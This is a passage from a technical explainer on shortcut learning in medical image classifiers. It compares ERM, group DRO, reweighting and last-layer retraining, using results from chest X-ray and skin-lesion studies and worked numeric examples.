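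The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, strengthening the stronger of two features lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, two features whose learning is coupled, and a network so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights during training. This behaviour can be useful if the strong feature remains reliable after training, because a network that ignores weak features is also less likely to overfit them.

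Neither explanation covers an experiment in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The data resemble the running example, except that the disease sign is perfect. Each of the 1,000 training examples has 300 numbers. One is a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time, multiplied by 10 to strengthen its signal. Another is a stable feature that always matches the label, and the other 298 are random noise.

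Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier with the logarithmic loss and tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that used the stable feature would have made no mistakes. The trained classifier was right on every training example but on fewer than 40% of the test examples. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label, and only about 30% where it did not. A preference for simpler features cannot explain the result, because both features are equally simple. They also show that the data violate an assumption behind the theory of gradient starvation.

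One explanation uses the margin, which is the classifier's score multiplied by +1 or −1 so that it is positive when the answer is right. The logarithmic loss never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the margins. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent gradually approaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

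Using the stable feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1 to classify the 900 examples it gets right, and the sum is 0.01. This puts the remaining 100 examples on the wrong side, but the classifier can correct them by fitting the random noise in each one, which takes less weight when there are more noise dimensions. With 10,000 noise values per example instead of 298, the sum for the shortcut and the fitted noise together is below 0.2 by a rough calculation, compared with 1 for the stable feature.

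Fitting the noise helps only with the training examples. A new patient who contradicts the shortcut has different noise, so the classifier relies on the shortcut and is usually wrong. Puli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, accuracy on such patients is at most 50% if fewer than a tenth of the training examples contradict the shortcut, there are enough noise dimensions for the number of those examples, and the shortcut is strong enough.

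The theorem applies to linear classifiers and assumes how strong the shortcut is. A pacemaker's bright, sharp outline may well produce a stronger signal in a network than the haze of a small effusion, but Puli and colleagues did not test this on medical images. They did test loss functions that discourage large differences in margin, using bird photographs in which the background was correlated with the species. These loss functions raised the networks' worst-group accuracy from 71% to between 76% and 81%. This supports the explanation, although each result averages only two runs and the loss functions could also have helped in other ways.

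In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied models far larger than necessary to fit every training example. They found that making a model larger could lower its average test error while raising its error on minority groups. In a linear case, they traced this to a bias towards solutions that memorise fewer examples.

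In the running example, a large network that uses the device has to memorise 100 exceptions, while one that uses the sign has to memorise the 150 images in which the sign is wrong. A preference for less memorisation therefore favours the device. If the sign were right in 95% of images, a network that used it would have to memorise only 50, and the same preference would favour the sign. So this preference does not explain why a network relies on the device when the sign is perfect, as in the experiment by Puli and colleagues. Their classifier also had fewer weights than training examples, so a model does not have to be oversized to learn a shortcut.

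Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found in simulations and on two image data sets that the harm to minority groups depends on the relative sizes of the groups and on how clear the spurious signal is. Discarding majority examples gave large models a low error on minority groups, but giving minority examples more weight did not. Group DRO can fail for a similar reason when a network fits all its training data.

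None of these experiments used medical images, and the mechanisms can operate together. Data in which a perfect sign is always visible probably represent many diagnoses poorly, since a small effusion or pneumothorax can be hard to see. In such cases the artefact may add information about the training labels, and it may also be easier for the network to learn than the sign of disease.

### Early layers and early epochs

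If a network learns artefacts because they are easy, they should appear early in training and in its early layers. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) tested this using prediction depth. After each layer, an image is classified using the labels of the training images with the most similar internal representations. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this classification stops changing, so a low value means that the image is easy for the network.

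The first experiment used images in two halves. The lower half showed a coat or a dress, which the network was meant to recognise, and the upper half showed an artefact that matched the label in every training image. In one version the artefact was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, with an average depth of 6.8, compared with 3.9 for the clothes. In another it was a handwritten digit, with a depth of 2.2.

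Both networks scored above 99% on held-out images of the same kind. After Murali and colleagues blanked out the upper half of each image, the network trained with aeroplanes and cars was still right on 99% of images, while the one trained with digits was right on 51%, which is chance. The correlation was equally strong in both versions. Murali and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier for the network to learn than the real one. If so, the same artefact can harm one type of network but not another.

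Their chest X-ray tests used a 121-layer network. In their COVID-19 and pneumonia data sets, sick and healthy patients again came mostly from different sources. For both tasks, the network's prediction on many images was settled within the first four layers, although radiologists find the tasks difficult. Heat maps for the fourth layer highlighted areas outside the lungs.

The pneumothorax experiment used X-rays from the NIH collection with chest drains labelled. After one pass through the training data, the distribution of prediction depths had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two peaks barely changed during the rest of training, while the peak at layer 88 grew as the network learned harder images. Heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other artefacts. Measured against the same healthy patients, the finished network had an AUC of 0.94 for sick patients with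 a drain and 0.74 for those without.

The heat maps alone would be weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier. A more direct test compared two data sets with the same healthy patients. The average prediction depth was 53 in the set where every sick patient had a drain and 75 in the set where none did, so the drain made the task considerably easier for the network. Smaller pneumothoraces in patients without a drain could again explain some of the difference.

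Murali and colleagues suggest monitoring prediction depth during training, because the suspicious peaks appeared within two epochs in all their data sets, while the accuracy and AUC curves looked normal. An early peak is only a warning, however, because a large, obvious pneumothorax might also be easy to classify. Someone has to judge whether the task should be that easy.

A check limited to the first epochs might also miss artefacts that a network learns more slowly. Joshi and colleagues built two versions of a four-class image data set, one with a spurious feature that the network learned quickly and one with a more varied spurious feature that it learned later. In both versions, the network learned the spurious feature before the true one. ERM's average accuracy was about 96% on both, but its worst-group accuracy was 22% with the quickly learned feature and 29% with the slower one.

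### Retraining the last layer

A network may have learned to detect the disease sign even if its predictions don't depend on it. In most image classifiers, a feature extractor containing nearly all the layers represents the image as a set of numbers called features. A final linear layer then computes a weighted sum of these features. If some features describe the fluid and others describe the pacemaker, the mistake may come mainly from the final layer's weights.

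Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, examined this possibility with deep feature reweighting, a method from earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ordinary ERM.
2. Discard the final layer and leave the feature extractor unchanged.
3. Take held-out images with equal numbers from every group, and compute their features.
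4. Fit a new linear classifier to those features by logistic regression.

The method repeats the last two steps on ten random balanced subsets and averages the resulting weights. In the balanced images the artefact does not predict the diagnosis, so using it alone would not help the new layer classify them. If the classifier then does well in every group, the features must have contained the relevant information before the new layer was trained.

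On the bird photographs, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and retraining the final layer raised it to 91.1%. Group DRO reached 90.6% without retraining and 90% with it. Results on the other data sets were similar, so Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO helps mostly by weighting the features better and does little to improve the features themselves.

This is consistent with the experiments of Shah and colleagues, which measured what affected a network's output, not what its earlier layers contained. We can therefore explain why the classifier relies on the artefact without assuming that it failed to learn the sign.

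However, the bird photographs are an unusually favourable test, because the network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Retraining only the final layer, with the ImageNet features unchanged, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Most of the useful features therefore came from the earlier training, and ERM on the biased data only had to preserve them. A network trained on everyday photographs is much less likely to have learned the signs of a pneumothorax.

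Izmailov and colleagues also tested pneumothorax classifiers on CXR14, the NIH collection. They calculated one AUC for sick patients with a drain against healthy patients and another for sick patients without a drain against healthy patients, and reported the lower of the two. Retraining the final layer raised this worst-group AUC from 0.69 to 0.72. For networks trained with equal weight on the sick and healthy classes, it rose from 0.71 to 0.73.

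These gains are small, and the experiment could not apply the method in full. The researchers knew of no healthy patients in the data with a drain, so they could not balance the groups. Instead, they retrained the final layer on all the held-out images. They report that the X-ray networks were often hard to improve by retraining this layer and suggest that the original final layers already weighted the features correctly. If so, the AUC of 0.72, which is still poor, reflects a weakness in the features or the images. Training on X-rays did improve the features, since retrained final layers performed better after that training than before it.

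Müller and Berens's results give another reason not to assume that ERM learns good features for medical images. They trained a network to predict effusion from two numbers in its internal representation, using CheXpert images in which sex and effusion matched the usual pairing 95% of the time. On balanced test data, a simple classifier that used only those two numbers was right about the patient's sex in 85% of cases and about effusion in 68%. Oversampling the small groups during training raised the effusion figure to 76%, and some methods that separated the two attributes reached 80%. ERM had therefore retained less information about the disease than the network could have learned. However, two numbers leave little room for both attributes, so a standard network with hundreds of features might lose less.

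Deep feature reweighting also requires artefact labels and held-out images from every group. With the proportions of the running example, a held-out set of 1,000 images would supply a balanced subset of 200 for fitting the final layer, 50 from each group. If one group is absent, the available images cannot form a subset balanced across all four.

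## How group DRO trains a classifier, and what it gains over ERM

Where ERM weights each group by its share of the training images, group DRO minimises the largest of the group losses:

min over θ of max { L(sick, device), L(sick, no device), L(healthy, device), L(healthy, no device) }

As before, θ stands for the network's weights and each L is the average loss within one group. Sagawa and colleagues also write the objective with a second set of weights, q, one for each group:

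min over θ, max over q, of q₁L₁(θ) + q₂L₂(θ) + q₃L₃(θ) + q₄L₄(θ)

The four values of q cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A weighted average of the group losses never exceeds the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when all the weight is on the worst group, so the two formulas have the same solution. In the second formula, each choice of q describes a hospital with a different mix of the four groups, and group DRO minimises the loss under the least favourable mix. This protection covers only mixtures of groups in the training data, so it does not extend to a new type of implant or an unfamiliar scanner.

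### One update of the group weights

Finding the worst group exactly would mean calculating the loss on every training image before each step. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues avoids this by adjusting q a little at a time:

1. Pick one of the groups at random, each with the same probability, and draw an image from it.
2. Compute the network's loss on that image.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
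4. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the network with the gradient of the image's loss, multiplied by the group's new weight.

Suppose all four weights start at 0.25 and the network already relies on the device, with a loss of 0.1 in the large groups and 1.2 in the small ones. A step size of 0.5 makes the change in the weights easy to see.

| Group | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | 0.25 × multiplier | New weight | ERM weight |
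|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, device | 0.1 | 1.051 | 0.263 | 0.183 | 0.45 |
| Sick, no device | 1.2 | 1.822 | 0.456 | 0.317 | 0.05 |
| Healthy, device | 1.2 | 1.822 | 0.456 | 0.317 | 0.05 |
| Healthy, no device | 0.1 | 1.051 | 0.263 | 0.183 | 0.45 |

The table updates all four groups at once. Updating them one after another, with the network unchanged in between, gives the same weights.

The two small groups now have 63% of the total weight, compared with 10% under ERM. The earlier change, which lowered the loss by 0.2 in the majority groups and raised it by 1.5 in the small ones, reduced the average loss under ERM but would now raise the weighted loss by 0.88.

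If the losses stayed the same, five such updates would give the small groups 94% of the weight. In practice, the network improves on the small groups as their weight grows. Once all groups have the same loss, their multipliers are equal and the weights stop changing. Weight moves back towards the large groups only if their loss becomes higher than that of the small groups.

An earlier algorithm updated the model using only the group with the highest average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version shifts weight between groups gradually. They prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps if the loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate local minima. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the proof does not cover an X-ray classifier, but the algorithm also worked well on the networks they trained. It took less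 than 5% longer than ordinary training.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that the group weights can collapse onto a single hard group when the step size is high and the data set is small. One group in that study, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only five training scans. To counter the collapse, the study added a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality.

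### The price in the two-cue example

In the earlier example with two cues, the classifier trained with ERM had a loss of 1.40 in the small groups, while a classifier that used only the sign of disease had a loss of 0.42 in every group.

The sign-only classifier is the group DRO solution because any reliance on the device leaves some group with a loss above 0.42. Relying on the device in the usual direction lowers the loss in the majority groups and raises it in the small ones, and relying on it in the opposite direction does the reverse.

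The group DRO classifier is 5 points less accurate than the ERM classifier on average, but it is 85% accurate in every group. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the patient population. If the usual pairing of device and diagnosis holds in fewer than 85% of patients, the group DRO classifier is also more accurate on average.

### Adjusting for the size of the group

The objective uses losses on training images, which understate the losses on new patients, especially for a small group whose few images a network can easily memorise. Sagawa and colleagues measured this gap on the photographs of water birds and land birds mentioned earlier. Even with strong regularisation (the next section explains why group DRO needs it), accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group.

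Their correction adds a term that grows as the group gets smaller:

min over θ of max over g of [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ]

Here n_g is the number of training images in group g and C is a constant that the developer chooses. The term does not depend on the network, so it leaves each group's gradient unchanged and affects only the group weights. In the running example, C = 2 adds 0.09 to the loss of the group of 450 and 0.28 to the loss of the group of 50. The small group then counts as the worse one until its training loss is 0.19 below the large group's. In the worked update, the new weights would be 0.172 and 0.328 instead of 0.183 and 0.317. The term would not affect ERM, because adding a constant to an average does not change where its minimum lies.

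On the bird photographs, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. C = 2 worked best on the birds, while C = 4 favoured the small groups so much that the classifier did worse on the large ones.

The developer chooses C by comparing settings on validation images kept out of training. Sagawa and colleagues were able to build a bird validation set in which each type of bird appeared equally often against water and land, and they warn that tuning would be noisier with a skewed set. A random validation set of 100 images from the running example would contain about five from each small group, so one more error in a group would lower its accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

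### Reweighting and resampling

A simpler remedy multiplies the loss on each image by a fixed weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. In the running example, each image in a small group would count nine times as much as one in a large group, so all four groups would have equal weight throughout training. Resampling achieves the same balance by drawing images from the small groups more often.

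Reweighting and resampling produce the same gradient on average, but individual training steps differ. With reweighting, a random batch of 20 images has a 36% chance of containing no sick patients without a device, and when one appears, its gradient has an unusually large weight. With resampling, the batch contains five such patients on average, each with the ordinary weight. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, explain mathematically why resampling tends to do better when training uses small random batches, and confirm this in regression and classification experiments.

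The group DRO algorithm already resamples, because it picks each group with equal probability. If q stayed at 0.25, the algorithm would be balanced resampling with smaller steps. Group DRO also adjusts q in response to the losses, which matters when some groups are harder to fit than others. This adjustment is unnecessary in the two-cue example, because the sign is equally reliable in all four groups and equal weights already lead to the sign-only classifier.

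Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on the two photograph collections and on pairs of sentences. For each pair, the model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Words such as "never" were correlated with contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Data | ERM | Balanced resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
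| Birds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Celebrities | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Resampling alone achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain over ERM on the photographs, but it did worse than ERM on the sentence pairs, apparently because the model fitted the rare group at the expense of the others.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing groups or classes matched the best methods of the time, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them. A fair test of group DRO should therefore include balanced resampling and give both methods the same validation images.

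In theory, group DRO can also reach solutions that no fixed weighting of the groups can, if the loss is not convex. If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights always leads to the group DRO solution, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Sagawa and colleagues give a non-convex example with two data points and a model with one parameter. One parameter value keeps the larger of the two losses at 0.6, but every weighted average of the losses is lowest at a value where one of them is 1.0.

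Responding to the losses also has a drawback, because a high loss can mean that a group is inherently hard to diagnose. Suppose that sick patients without a device have such small effusions that no classifier can bring their loss below 0.5, while another group has a loss of 0.4 that could fall to 0.1. Group DRO would concentrate on the first group, even though only the second group's loss can fall. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. Its method subtracts an estimate of each group's best achievable loss from the group's actual loss and minimises the largest remainder.

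Group DRO also treats all images within a group alike. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a variant from 2021, group-conditional DRO, that adds weights for individual images in case the groups do not capture every spurious correlation.

### The McGill study of dots and devices

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO on two sets of chest X-rays. The first came from the public RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge dataset. The team drew a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels at the centre of most images with pneumonia and a few healthy ones. The second was the CheXpert set of effusions and real devices described at the beginning.

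| | Pneumonia and dots | Effusion and devices |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, artefact | 5,413 | 2,600 |
| Sick, no artefact | 1,526 | 260 |
| Healthy, artefact | 883 | 350 |
| Healthy, no artefact | 7,968 | 3,456 |
| Network | AlexNet | ResNet-50, pre-trained |

Kumar and colleagues split each dataset at random, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. On both datasets, group DRO was more accurate than ERM in the two small groups and about as accurate in the two large ones.

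They also wanted to know which features each classifier used, so they trained a CycleGAN to edit the X-rays. A CycleGAN is a pair of image generators that work in opposite directions, one turning images of sick patients into healthy-looking ones and the other doing the reverse. Several requirements shape the edits:

- The edited image must stay close to the original.
- A second network, the discriminator, compares it with real images of the target class, which pushes the generator towards realistic results.
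- The classifier under study, whose weights no longer change, must assign the edited image to the target class.
- Passing the edited image through the opposite generator must restore the original.

Because the edit has to change the classifier's prediction, it can show which features the classifier relies on. If a classifier diagnoses effusion from the pacemaker, erasing the pacemaker is enough to change the prediction to healthy, but if it relies on the fluid, the generator has to remove the fluid. The edits for ERM classifiers mostly altered the dots and devices, while those for group DRO classifiers altered the areas where the disease should appear and left the artefacts largely intact.

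To put a number on this, Kumar and colleagues introduced the Spurious Correlation Latching Score (SCLS):

SCLS = |d(x) − d(x_cf)|

Here x is the original image, x_cf is the edited one, and d is a separate classifier that estimates the probability that an image contains the artefact. Suppose d gives an X-ray with a pacemaker a score of 0.95. If the edit erases the pacemaker and the score falls to 0.10, the SCLS is 0.85. If the edit clears the fluid but keeps the pacemaker, and the score falls only to 0.92, the SCLS is 0.03.

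| Average over the edited images | Dots, ERM | Dots, group DRO | Devices, ERM | Devices, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLS | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Change in the disease prediction | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Structural similarity to the original (%) | 98.03 | 98.44 | 98.21 | 98.36 |
| Pixel difference from the original | 7.68 | 7.86 | 4.93 | 5.68 |

The two training methods score almost the same on the three standard measures, because erasing a pacemaker and clearing the fluid can both reverse the prediction with a small edit. The SCLS separates them clearly on both sets of images.

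### How much the McGill results establish

The drop in SCLS is good evidence that group DRO changed what the classifiers relied on, because the comparison within each set used the same kind of generator and the same measure. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because Kumar and colleagues show the group accuracies only in a bar chart, without the numbers, and some groups are small. A 20% test split of the CheXpert images contains about 52 sick patients without a device and 70 healthy patients with one, so one image changes a group's accuracy by one to two percentage points. Kumar and colleagues also did not test balanced resampling, which might have produced much of the same gain.

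The strength of the correlation in the pneumonia set is also uncertain. Kumar and colleagues write that they added the dot to 90% of the sick images, but by their counts it was 78% (5,413 of 6,939). The dot appears in 10% of the healthy images, as intended. If the counts are right, a rule based only on the dot would classify 85% of all the images correctly.

On the CheXpert images, the device detector d had an AUC of only 0.82, compared with 1.0 for the dots, so it could miss the erasure of a device or respond to a change elsewhere. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) discusses this weakness of judging one classifier with another that may have its own shortcuts. For instance, a detector that partly infers devices from fluid would understate the score when an edit removes only the device and overstate it when an edit removes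 only the fluid. That error would make ERM and group DRO look more alike than they are, so it cannot explain the gap between 0.76 and 0.22.

The discriminator also trains the generator to make edited images look like real healthy X-rays. Only 9% of those contain a device, so the generator may learn to remove devices even if the classifier ignores them. This may account for some of the remaining 0.22. A low SCLS does not prove that a classifier relies on signs of the disease, because a classifier that relied on a text marker instead of the device would also score low.

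SCLS values from different studies are not comparable, as a later experiment by the same research group shows. *DeCoDEx* (Fathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) edited X-rays from a larger CheXpert subset with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many steps. For an ERM classifier and real devices, the SCLS was 0.20 without any guidance to preserve the devices, slightly below the 0.22 that group DRO achieved in 2023. But the classifier, data and generator were all different, and the edits changed the disease prediction by only 0.38 on average, compared with 0.88 in the earlier study.

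Fathi and colleagues also published the group accuracies, in per cent, that the 2023 paper lacks. Both their data sets came from CheXpert, one with added dots and one with real devices.

| Test group | Dots, ERM | Dots, group DRO | Devices, ERM | Devices, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, artefact | 97 | 90 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Sick, no artefact | 2.2 | 61.8 | 75.2 | 83.4 |
| Healthy, artefact | 8 | 56.0 | 84.9 | 77.3 |
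| Healthy, no artefact | 100 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 |

With dots, ERM learned something close to the pure device rule, and group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 2.2% to 56%. Average accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in the training data, fell only from 86.7% to 86.2%.

The real devices affected ERM's accuracy much less, and group DRO raised accuracy in one small group but lowered it in the other. Compared with ERM, it correctly classified about 11 more of the 138 sick patients without a device, but about 10 fewer of the 138 healthy patients with one. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 77.3%. The accuracy gap between patients with and without a device narrowed from 17.5 to 9.3 points among the sick, but widened from 2.1 to 11.1 points among the healthy. These figures give little reason to think that group DRO made the classifier less dependent on devices overall.

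Using a related measure on the bird photographs, Cohen and colleagues found that group DRO weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. They edited each image to change the bird classifier's prediction, then divided the resulting change in a separate background classifier's output by the change in the bird prediction. A value of 0 means that the edits did not affect the background classifier. The average for the water-background classifier was 0.35 with the baseline network and 0.25 with group DRO.

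In both McGill studies, the researchers knew which training images contained the artefact, because they had drawn the dots themselves and CheXpert comes with labels for support devices. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group DRO needs such labels for every training and validation image, which a hospital would rarely have for an artefact nobody had suspected.

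## Why group DRO can fail even when the groups are labelled

Group DRO weights each group according to its loss on the training images. It can fail when a group's loss is low even though the model relies on a shortcut, or when it is high for a reason other than a shortcut.

### Memorised images

A large network can classify a training image correctly by memorising its details. Suppose that, in the running example, a network uses the device to classify 900 images and memorises the other 100. If it gives every correct diagnosis a probability of 99.9%, the loss is 0.001 in all four groups. A network that had learned to recognise the disease could have the same four losses, so the worst-group objective would be the same for both. Because the losses are equal across groups, the group weights also stop changing. The difference appears only with new patients, when the network that relies on the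 device gives a negative result to sick patients without one.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2019 on their bird photographs, celebrity photographs and sentence pairs. With the usual training settings, every network ended with a worst-group accuracy of at least 99% on the training data, whether trained with ERM or group DRO. They then tried two forms of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The first, an L2 penalty, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. They raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for the birds and 0.1 for the celebrities. The second, early stopping, ends training after a small, fixed number of passes through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, in per cent.

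| Setting | Birds, ERM | Birds, group DRO | Celebrities, ERM | Celebrities, group DRO | Sentences, ERM | Sentences, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On the celebrity photos, group DRO had no advantage until regularisation stopped the network from memorising the training data. A stronger regularisation penalty did not help on the sentence pairs, where only early stopping worked.

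Regularisation made ERM worse on both sets of photographs. When a network cannot fit every image, ERM favours errors on the small groups because they add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty on the bird photographs, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% even on the training images, while group DRO kept it at 97.5%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes regularisation as making the network rely on causal features instead of memorising. The ERM results suggest that it does so only with an objective that protects the small groups.

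### Why the weights can stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) give a mathematical explanation in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. Their theory covers every method that weights each training image at each step and minimises the weighted loss, including ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO.

An example with three training images shows the idea. All three patients are sick; two have a device and one does not. A linear model should give each image a score of +1, and a negative score means "healthy". Its inputs are the device (+1 if present, −1 if absent) and, for each image, one random detail that no other image contains. The loss is the squared difference between the score and +1, and all weights start at zero.

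Each training step adds some multiple of each of the three images' inputs to the model's weights, and reweighting changes only the size of those multiples. Only one combination gives all three images a score of exactly +1, and it is 0.75 times each image with a device plus 1.25 times the image without one. The model's weight on the device is then 0.75 + 0.75 − 1.25 = 0.25. A new sick patient without a device, whose X-ray contains none of the memorised details, therefore gets a score of −0.25 and a negative result. If training continues until the loss is zero, ERM ends at this solution, and so does a method that counts the image without a device a hundred times as much.

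Reweighting does change the path that training takes. Under ERM, the first step gives the device a positive weight, but if patients with and without a device count equally, the device's weight is still zero after that step. This is one reason to stop training early. Deleting one of the two images with a device also helps, because it changes the end point of training so that the final weight on the device is zero. This fits the earlier finding that discarding majority examples helped very large models when reweighting did not.

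Zhai and colleagues prove the result for linear models with more weights than training examples. They extend it to very wide neural networks, where the reweighted network's predictions get closer to those of ERM as the width grows. When they trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, ERM, fixed example weights and group DRO all converged to the same solution. Mild regularisation does not change the result; according to their analysis, it has to be strong enough to lower performance on the training data significantly. *Contextures* (2025) restates the theory and extends it to momentum and Adam, two common refinements of gradient descent, as long as the training loss reaches zero.

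The proofs for wide networks assume a squared loss, unlimited training time and image weights that settle at positive values, so they describe real classifiers only roughly. On the bird photographs, for example, the ERM and group DRO networks trained with the usual settings both classified every training image correctly, yet group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher. Memorisation removed only part of group DRO's benefit there, whereas it removed all of it on the celebrity photographs.

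### High loss without bias

Once regularisation keeps the group losses above zero, group DRO raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. That group may be hard to diagnose without being underrepresented. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, having few training images never increases the part of the error that no model could remove.

Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, saw this happen with skin lesions. This team, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, is not the McGill team led by another Kumar. They used photographs from the ISIC archive, where bandages appeared with benign lesions but not with malignant ones. To create a rare group, they pasted bandages onto some malignant images. Their training set had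 these groups:

| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Benign, no bandage | 4,843 |
| Benign, bandage | 4,890 |
| Malignant, no bandage | 5,205 |
| Malignant, bandage | 100 |

Here the shortcut works only for images with a bandage. In the training set, 98% of these are benign, so a network can classify nearly all of them correctly from the bandage alone. The images without a bandage are split about evenly between benign and malignant, so the network has to use features of the lesion to classify them.

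The team trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, which had already learned from everyday photographs. These are the accuracies:

| Training method | Average of the groups | Malignant, bandage | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.803 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Fixed weights, equal for each group | 0.793 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Group DRO | 0.846 | 0.763 | 0.760 |
| Group DRO with size adjustment | 0.866 | 0.803 | 0.786 |

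Group DRO had the intended effect on accuracy, but the team found that during training it had raised the weights of the two groups without bandages, not the weight of the rare group. They explain that averaging the loss within each group already gave the 100 rare images as much influence as the 5,000 or so in each of the other groups. The network fitted the rare images early, and their loss fell. The highest remaining losses were in the groups without bandages, as one would expect if the artefact does not help to classify those images.

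The study's size adjustment changed this by adding 1/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. The added term is 0.100 for the rare group and about 0.014 for each of the others. Unlike the loss, it does not shrink during training, so once the network fits all the groups about equally well, the difference of 0.086 keeps moving weight towards the rare group. With a step size of 0.01, this difference would multiply the rare group's weight relative to the others by ten in about 2,700 updates. In the experiment, the term came to dominate the weighting, and accuracy in the rare group rose from 0.763 to 0.803.

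It is unclear why fixed equal weights raised the rare group's accuracy only to 0.593, while plain group DRO reached 0.763 even as it moved weight to other groups. The difference could come from sampling. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues draws from each group equally often, whereas about 80% of random batches of 32 images would contain no rare image. Alternatively, the extra weight on malignant lesions without bandages may have helped the network learn to recognise malignant lesions in general. The study does not test either explanation.

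It does provide more direct evidence that a high loss is a poor sign of bias. Of the training images selected because the ERM network performed badly on them, only 1.05% to 2.75% belonged to the rare group. Giving those images more weight left accuracy in the rare group at 0.550, about the same as with ERM.

The pasted bandages are a weakness of the experiment. The bandages in the benign images are real, so traces of the editing could have helped the network identify the rare group. That might partly explain why it fitted those images so quickly.

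A high loss can also come from the group label itself. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, point out that some of the bird photographs show both land and water. If the background of such a photograph of a land bird is labelled "water", the image's loss may be misleadingly high for its group. They replace the single label with a probability for each background and multiply the image's loss by that probability when calculating each group's loss. An image that is 60% land and 40% water then counts as 0.6 of an image in one group and 0.4 in the other. Worst-group accuracy was only slightly higher than with ordinary group DRO, rising from 90.7% to 91.0% on the birds and from 88.7% to 90.0% on the celebrities. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

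### One group's gain and another's loss

A single network serves all the groups, so a change that helps one can harm another. In the McGill study of real devices, group DRO raised accuracy in one small group and lowered it in the other. The Rochester team found a larger trade-off on the Fitzpatrick data, a set of photographs graded by skin type from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest).

The photographs show benign growths, malignant growths and non-neoplastic conditions, which are not growths. Three diagnoses and six skin types make 18 groups. Malignant growths account for 15.4% of the training images of type 1 skin but only 9.6% of those of type 6, while the share of non-neoplastic conditions rises from 69.6% to 83.5%. This correlation is much weaker than the one with bandages, but it was already present in the images. ERM's AUC followed the same pattern and was lower for malignant growths on dark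 skin and for non-neoplastic conditions on light skin.

| AUC | ERM | Fixed equal weights | Group DRO | Group DRO, size-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, types 1–2 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.852 |
| Malignant, types 5–6 | 0.810 | 0.853 | 0.848 | 0.877 |
| Non-neoplastic, types 1–2 | 0.777 | 0.780 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| Non-neoplastic, types 5–6 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.825 | 0.788 |
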